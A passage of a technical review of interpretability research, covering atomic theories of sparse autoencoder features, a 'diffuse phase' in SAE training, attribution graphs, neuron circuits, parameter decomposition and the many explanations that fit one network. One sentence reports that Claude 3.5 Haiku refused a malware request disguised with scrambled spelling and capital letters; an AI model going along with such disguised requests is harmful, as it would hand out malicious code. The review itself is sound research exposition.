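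According to the theory, a parent can disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents whose directions are sums of several atomic directions. Suppose a text about cats has the vector pet + cat and a text about dogs has the vector pet + dog. An SAE with only one latent for pets will mix all three directions and activate that latent on both texts. It will reproduce the cat text as pet + 0.5 cat + 0.5 dog, with a squared error of 0.5. With two latents, it will learn pet + cat and pet + dog, and neither will activate on all pets. With three latents, it can learn the atoms pet, cat and dog.

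In this example, however, two latents give zero error with only one active at a time, so a third would not improve the SAE. A third becomes useful when "pet" and "cat" vary independently, as when a text about veterinary bills is strongly about pets but only slightly about cats. Whether the parent returns therefore depends on much the same condition as whether the colours and shapes are unique.

### Tests on two embedding models

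Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that programs can compare texts. They used about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

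The first prediction was that many latents in small SAEs would reappear in all the larger ones. A latent counted as persistent if every larger SAE contained its own partner for that latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the two. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be this similar.

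They also trained second SAEs for Gemini that differed only in their random seed, which helps in interpreting these figures:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in a second Gemini run of the same size | Persistent in all larger SAEs, Gemini | Persistent in all larger SAEs, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

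At 32,768 latents, about half of Gemini's latents persisted, but only slightly more than half reappeared in another SAE of the same size, so much of the failure to persist may come from the random seed rather than from splitting. In the smallest SAE, nearly all latents reappeared in a second run, but about 40% had no match in at least one larger SAE. A latent can therefore be highly reproducible at one size without persisting at every larger size. Latents that persist up to 131,072 could also lack a match in a still larger dictionary, which nobody has checked.

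More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. But this would also happen if SAEs learned common patterns more reliably because they saw more examples of them, whether or not those patterns were atoms.

The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different data would share features. Peng and colleagues divided the texts in several ways, such as separating Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each collection. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections. For principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Principal components are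 a weak baseline, however, because when two of them explain nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate both, so few should match.

### The return of lost parents

The third prediction was that large SAEs would have latents for both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested it with word prefixes, cities grouped by country and continent, and biological species grouped from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they chose the latent that best detected it on half the examples and tested that latent on the other half. On average, detection at every level was best in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. They had to put each city's name in a question such as "what continent is Paris in", because no SAE reliably detected continents from the names alone.

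The latent for words beginning with "a" returns as predicted. In Gemini's SAE with 512 latents, one latent detected 96% of the words beginning with "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" detected only 24%, 34% and 39% of these words, respectively, and separate latents detected the two-letter prefixes instead. With 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" detected 95%, 93% and 98%, and the two-letter prefixes still had separate latents.

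Size may not be the main reason for this recovery. The two smaller SAEs used 32 active latents and the largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues gave smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This helps the atomic theory, because splitting need not mean that features divide without end. But it weakens the evidence that a larger dictionary alone recovers lost parent features.

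### "Food" and "Hash browns"

Peng and colleagues also looked for hierarchies without choosing the categories in advance. They counted one latent as the parent of another if it was active on at least about 70% of the texts that activated the child, was at least five times as common in those texts as in the data as a whole, and was also active on many other texts. The largest Gemini SAE had 114,762 such pairs. One chain runs from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns", and another from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane".

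If these latents are atoms, then atoms can come from any level of generality, because they are the entries whose sums make up the model's vectors. "Food" has many latents below it in the taxonomy, but it is just as atomic as "Hash browns". A text about hash browns can activate all three latents in its chain, with the most specific one adding what the others leave out.

The method relies on activation coverage, which Cao and colleagues found can pair unrelated latents. Requiring the parent to be five times as common as usual excludes latents active on a large share of all texts, but it doesn't test whether parent and child both contribute to the same concept. Peng and colleagues chose the displayed chains by hand, so the chains don't show how many of the other pairs make sense.

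The tests also give no estimate of M. The postulate makes the number of atoms finite, but larger SAEs kept adding rarer latents at every size tested. So an atomic theory could be right about "Food" without determining how specific the last atom below it is.

Continuous features are another difficulty, because each atom is a single direction with a strength. Peng and colleagues examined only the activations of twelve month-related latents on the 366 dates of the year. These activations formed a curved shape, so ordinary atoms can produce what looks like a multidimensional feature. The researchers chose the latents by inspection, and the result doesn't show whether the twelve latents or the whole shape is the better unit.

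### From embedding models to inner layers

Embedding models are convenient for testing the theory, but their vectors are final outputs that no later layer uses, so researchers can't use them to check whether an atom has a role in further computation. A language model's residual stream also has to carry information for several later steps, including bookkeeping that might never appear in a summary of a text. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test.

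*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes a different theory of atoms and examines activity inside Gemma and Llama models. The theory requires atoms to explain that activity accurately and to remain stable when the text changes. Neurons and ordinary SAE latents didn't fully meet both requirements, but units found by a new method came much closer. This supports searching for atoms inside language models, but not assuming that ordinary SAE latents are already atoms.

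There is some evidence that different embedding models share features. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 pairs of latents in the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs whose activations correlated at 0.7 or higher, including latents for mechanical bearings, butter and sign languages. This suggests that different models may represent the same atoms with different directions. But 11,000 is only about 8% of each dictionary, and any system that learns from a large collection of writing might group texts about butter together.

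### The diffuse phase

Even if a model has atoms, SAE training might not find them. Researchers can test this with artificial data, for which they know the right answer. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran such a test, using a design set in advance by a research agenda called MAIS. The results were much worse than in Peng and colleagues' simulations.

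The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. In versions without hierarchy, each feature was present on one input in 32, so an input had eight features on average, with strengths between 1 and 2. In others, up to 128 features were children that appeared only with their parents. The SAEs used the older design, which penalizes the sum of latent values. Plascencia counted a dictionary as recovered if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it was close to a sum of two features but not to either one.

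Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 in each of ten settings. None recovered the dictionary, and none showed a merge. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent (0.42%) reached the threshold. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. The best of 256 random directions would reach a similarity of only about a third, so the SAEs had learned something about the features but were far from finding them.

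The SAEs nonetheless reproduced the data almost perfectly, with an error of roughly a thousandth of the average squared length or less. They did this by activating a share of their latents about 10 to 28 times the share of features present. In the setting without hierarchy, about 123 of 256 latents were active on a typical input that contained eight features. Plascencia calls this combination of good reconstruction, poor alignment and many active latents the diffuse phase. In 64 dimensions, 123 active directions can be combined in many ways to produce the same vector, so accurate reconstruction is little evidence that the directions are right.

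Longer training didn't solve the problem. In the setting with the best alignment among SAEs of 256 latents, doubling the updates raised the typical similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also switched to the usual method of training on small random batches and ran 3,300 more SAEs across all 165 settings in the design. None recovered the dictionary or merged two features. A third of these SAEs couldn't have recovered all 256 features because they had only 128 latents, but even among the rest, no setting matched more than 4.6% of features on average.

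Hierarchy made little difference to the results, which is surprising because theory predicts that an optimal SAE will merge two nested features. But making a feature a child also reduced its frequency from one input in 32 to one in 1,024, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of rarity.

The diffuse phase doesn't refute the recovery principle, because Theorem 2 covers only dictionaries with at most K active entries, and an SAE with 123 active latents for eight features has too many. But the study challenges the further assumption that training will produce the dictionaries the theorem describes. It also shows that low reconstruction error isn't enough to tell whether training has produced one.

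Crowding may be part of the explanation. If all feature directions are random and K features are present in d dimensions, the reading along an absent feature's direction is typically about √(K/d) times the strength of the present features. This ratio is √(8/512), or about 0.13, in the simulations by Peng and colleagues and √(8/64), or about 0.35, in Plascencia's data, so true features are harder to distinguish from interference in Plascencia's experiment.

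The design of the SAE also seems to matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions and SAEs with 3,200 latents, of which about 20 were active. This gives an interference of about 0.45, even higher than in Plascencia's data. Three newer designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. TopK limits the number of active latents on each input, while BatchTopK, one of the unsuccessful designs, limits the average number across a batch. TopK's success would therefore fit a theory that counts the longest description, though one favourable setting isn't enough to show why it succeeded.

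In artificial data, researchers can set this limit to the true number of features. In a real model they don't know K, or whether any single K exists, since a long legal document may need many more features than a one-word query. Peng and colleagues' simulations tolerated some error in the limit, but setting it far too low made latents' activations much less persistent across sizes, even when their directions persisted.

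## Where computational explanations stop

The atoms in Peng and colleagues' theory have no parts within a single layer's vectors, but a network still has to compute them from something. Tracing that computation back must eventually reach a lowest level, because a network has finitely many parts and no loops. Researchers who have traced it back have stopped at pixels, word fragments, neurons, weights and the errors of their own models, but not all of these are lowest levels in the network itself.

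### From dog heads to pixels

The best-known example of explaining features by simpler features comes from *Zoom In*, which examined the image classifier InceptionV1. An early layer has detectors for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects a simpler curve detector to the 60-pixel detector for the same orientation. The positive weights in this grid lie along a curve, so the 60-pixel detector responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The next layer combines curve detectors into detectors for circles and other complex shapes.

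The circuit for dog heads spans four layers. The network assembles a head from eyes, a snout, fur and a tongue, separately for left-facing and right-facing heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either.

Explaining each feature by the features in the layer below eventually leads to the first layer, where image networks usually learn Gabor filters. These respond to light and dark stripes at a particular angle, and they read the pixels directly. A much simpler filter might read two neighbouring pixels with weights of 1 and −1. If the left pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the filter gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If both have a brightness of 0.9, it gives 0. The filter detects a vertical edge, and the two weights and two pixel values fully explain how.

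The network doesn't compute the pixels from anything, so the chain of explanations ends with them. Whether they count as features depends on the definition. *Zoom In* defines a feature in its glossary as any function that turns the input into a single number, which would include the brightness of one pixel. But it reserves the term "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property a person can articulate, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A pixel's brightness is easy to articulate, but the pixel value is that brightness, not a response to it, so it can't be wrong in the way a curve detector is when it fires on something that isn't a curve. A pixel value also reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. A value of 0.9 could come from a dog's tooth or a car's headlamp, and moving the dog slightly to the left could change most of the pixel values even though the picture would still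 show a dog.

Edge detectors are the lowest features that a person can interpret, but even they can be explained further in terms of weights and pixels.

The explanation was not complete at every step. The researchers didn't understand the role of many small weights in the curve detectors. Features could also become harder to follow from one layer to the next. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The main account of curves is still well supported, because when the researchers used it to set the weights of a curve circuit by hand, the circuit behaved much like the original.

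### Tokens and errors in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the order of computation through language models. Much of the computation in a transformer happens in its MLPs, blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. An SAE describes the activations at one point, so it doesn't explain how an MLP turns its input into its output. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.

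The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, the latents there are

a₃ = σ(E₃x₃)

and the predicted output of the third MLP is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here D₁₃ is the matrix through which latents in layer 1 write to layer 3, and σ sets values below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty for using many latents.

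A replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP. The researchers built one with 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the first on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On 50% of these, the replacement model's most likely next token (a word or word fragment) matched the original model's.

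To match the original model more closely on a single prompt, the researchers added back whatever the transcoder had missed at each layer and position. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

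An attribution graph shows how this adjusted model reaches its output. The nodes are the active latents, the embeddings (initial vectors) of the prompt's tokens, the errors that the researchers added back, and the possible outputs. If latent s has activation aₛ and connects to latent t with weight w, the edge between them has the value

A = aₛw

The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold. For example, a latent might receive 1.5 from another latent, 0.8 from a token and 0.7 from an error, for a total of 3.0.

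One prompt introduced a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and began its acronym with N, and the model completed it with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" increase the activation of latents for saying D, A and G in the right positions, which support a latent for saying "DAG". Traced backwards, these paths end at the tokens of the three words. A token embedding is a more readable stopping point than a pixel because a person can look up which word it stands for. But like a pixel, it is something the network receives as input and doesn't have to compute.

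The graphs' explanations also stop at error nodes, which have no incoming edges and, as Ameisen and colleagues write, "pop out of nowhere". The original MLP used its input to compute the part of its output that an error node represents, so the error has causes inside the network that the graph omits.

In the largest transcoders, the average reconstruction error, or the share of the MLP outputs that the transcoders missed, was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, with 88 and 235 latents active per token. The effect on a particular answer can be larger, because errors enter at every step. Ameisen and colleagues therefore scored graphs in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from latents and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all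 the way back to tokens. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence on its output began at errors.

The two scores differ because errors compound at each step. Suppose a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, and the graph has one layer of latents between the tokens and the output. The completeness score is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence on the output traces back to tokens. With four steps instead of two, the share would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

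In some cases, errors hide almost all of the computation. Haiku refused a malware request that someone had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its cause.

Freezing the attention patterns creates another stopping point, which doesn't appear as a node in the graph. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model took information from that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't contain this reason because the attention patterns, which the network computed, are held fixed.

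Even the levels an explanation shows between the tokens and the output may not match the network's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered only one layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the Copenhagen signal step by step, the graph omits several levels of the computation.

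Experiments on the original models partly support the graphs. When the researchers switched off a latent, the effects on other latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned to that latent. The effects of a change matched the adjusted model's predictions fairly well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

### Neurons without an error term

Researchers can avoid error nodes by using the network's own neurons, which leave nothing to reconstruct. Most had not tried this for language models because they expected neuron circuits to be too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these circuits needn't be too large.

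They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, the faithfulness of a circuit is

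(m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that all of them have their average activations. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with no neurons and 3.65 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit and keeping everything else, which should destroy the preference if the circuit contains everything important.

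About 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller at the same level of faithfulness.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, researchers had usually taken "neurons" to mean the numbers in an MLP's output. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then multiplies the results by a matrix that mixes them to produce that output. The nonlinear function gives the separate neurons a special status that the mixed numbers lack, and circuits built from the mixed numbers were about 100 times larger. Second, the usual way of estimating each neuron's effect can be noisy in deep models, which caused the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues closed it with a method that replaces nonlinear operations with linear approximations specific to the input. They used the approximations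 only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits on the original model.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, so 200 of them could account for verb agreement even if none has a clear meaning on its own. However, Arora and colleagues report some groups of neurons that can be interpreted. When the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons handle the step from city to state, and changing their activations changes the answer.

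Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons less interpretable than transcoder latents and worse for building graphs. But they selected neurons by activation strength, not by effect on the answer, so the results may not conflict. The choice seems to be between units that are easier to interpret and units that leave no error.

Neurons aren't the lowest level either. The network computes a neuron's activation by multiplying thousands of inputs by weights and adding the results, so a researcher can still ask what those weights do.

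### Dividing the weights

Weights are a true stopping point, because training has fixed them before the network runs. But a list of millions of numbers explains very little. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide the weights into mechanisms that people can study. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

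The method treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes it as a sum of other vectors, called components, chosen so that each input needs as few of them as possible. The first version stored a full-length vector for every component, which took too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that uses less memory by splitting each weight matrix into smaller pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) developed this further and applied it to a small but complete language model.

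They write each weight matrix approximately as

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent. It multiplies U by the inner product of V and an activation x, so it reads one direction and writes another. In the elephant example, the circuit about mice could be a subcomponent that reads the elephant direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows superposition.

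The objective has four parts. The components must add up to the original weights, few of them should matter on any one input, the others should be removable in any combination without changing the output, and each should be simple. To decide which ones matter, a second network gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may keep any share of its strength. Training penalises changes in the model's output, both when these numbers are random and when an adversary chooses them to do as much damage as possible. The full loss is

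L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The third term penalises high causal importance. The fourth adds a penalty for subcomponents that matter on many inputs, to discourage combining unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent. The last penalises any part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out. The β's set the strength of each term.

The requirement about combinations makes the test stricter. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together might count both as unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the output by 2, so both matter under this test.

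The same requirement discourages the splitting that occurs in SAEs. Suppose a mechanism copies two coordinates from one layer to the next, using one subcomponent for each. For the activation (0.71, 0.71), both subcomponents are important. A decomposition could reduce this number to one by adding a third subcomponent that reads and writes the direction (0.71, 0.71) and reproduces the activation by itself. But the original two, now marked unimportant, may still be switched on. They would then add (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71), giving (1.42, 1.42), which is twice the correct output.

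Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training decompositions with half, one, two and four times their usual number of subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is the best evidence in the computational order for units that don't keep dividing as researchers add capacity. However, the subcomponents could have differed somewhat each time even though their number stayed about the same.

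The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The main decomposition used 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 had more than negligible importance, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. The researchers did not decompose the table of token vectors, which contains more than half of the parameters.

Many subcomponents had recognisable roles, including some in the attention layers, where attribution graphs stop. One responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention across the heads. A language model judge rated subcomponents about as coherent as ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored low importance values. But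 some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, one for positive inputs and one for negative.

The decomposition captures the model's behaviour only roughly. With every subcomponent switched on, it predicted text as well as the original model had after 82% of its training. With only the important ones on, it matched the original at between 8% and 12% of training. The unimportant subcomponents also couldn't always be removed without changing the predictions. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 320 steps, it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, because a search can add up tiny amounts of interference from many nearly irrelevant subcomponents, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

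The group also hasn't turned the subcomponents into a full explanation. Its graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graphs alone. That would require a description of how subcomponents combine at each neuron's nonlinear function, which the group has only begun to study.

### One computation, several feature sets

Complete knowledge of the weights still leaves open which features to put between them and the output. Suppose a network has to name an object as a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. One of its layers contains two numbers. The first, c, is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second, s, is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. The next layer computes four scores and chooses the highest:

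blue egg = c + s

blue cube = c − s

red egg = −c + s

red cube = −c − s

For a blue egg, c and s are both 1, so the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the network answers correctly.

The obvious description has two features, colour and shape. We could also describe the layer as having four features, one for each kind of object, with the blue-egg feature contributing the scores 2, 0, 0 and −2. If we had tested the network on only twenty pictures, we could give each picture its own feature and list the scores it produces. All three descriptions perfectly predict the network's answers to those twenty pictures.

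The three descriptions differ outside that set. For a purple egg, c might be 0 and s might be 1. The scores would then be 1, −1, 1 and −1, a tie between blue egg and red egg. The description in terms of colour and shape predicts this, while the other two have no entry for a purple egg. It also predicts, with a single rule, that reversing the sign of c turns every blue object into the corresponding red one. These are good reasons to regard colour and shape as the variables the network uses.

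A small complication can keep an SAE from finding them. Suppose blue eggs tend to be furry, and the layer contains a third number that is 0.4 for blue eggs and 0 for everything else. The best estimate of this number from colour and shape is 0.1 + 0.1c + 0.1s, which is wrong by 0.1 for every kind of object. Adding a feature for furriness would remove the error, but a blue egg would then need three active features. Four object latents reproduce all three numbers exactly with only one active at a time, so an SAE may well learn those instead, even though colour and shape still account for nearly all the variation in the layer.

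Coarser descriptions can reduce the testing needed. If a researcher can show that the network treats all blue eggs alike, testing one is as good as testing a thousand. Software testers divide inputs into classes for the same reason. Finer descriptions are useful because some knowledge may follow no general rule. A model that can give celebrities' birthdays has probably memorised them one by one, in which case a list of separate facts would accurately describe what it does.

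### Counting explanations of one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations can fit one network, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into a high range and a low range. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

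One neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations count as "high". For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.6 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If "high" means above 0.8, the neuron computes AND. If it means above 0.2, the neuron computes OR. If it means above 0.5, the neuron copies the first input.

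The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. For each algorithm, they searched for neurons whose activations could stand for its intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those activations with ones from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses.

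The number of explanations rose with the size of the network, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

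Some of this variety is harmless. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, there are two small circuits, and a full explanation should mention both. The choice between AND and OR for a single neuron arises only because the researchers reduced its activation to "high" or "low". Someone who kept the four values wouldn't have to choose. But most explanations that people can understand involve such simplifications, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

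Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. The requirement that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination is a step in this direction, but it wouldn't settle every case. If a network has two copies of a subcomponent and needs only one, a researcher could call either copy important and the other removable, and both answers would pass. Another option is to accept several explanations as long as each makes good predictions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from the tiny networks they studied, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size needs to show why.

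Not every set of levels is possible, though. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. Suppose a latent reads two digits separately, adds up their contributions and fires if the total is above a threshold. Let p(a, b) be this total for the digits a and b. Then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the latent fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The latent will therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and it can't be a detector for sums of exactly 5. The network needs at least one step in between. The graphs for addition do contain such a step, with latents for particular combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The architecture can thus require an intermediate level without determining which features must be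 there.

The tens of thousands of interpretations of the XOR network all concern the same 18 connections. People who disagree about whether a neuron computes AND or OR can still agree on every weight and every output. In any network, the computational order bottoms out in such connections by construction. But this doesn't guarantee that the connections are intelligible, or that only one set of features fits between them and the output.
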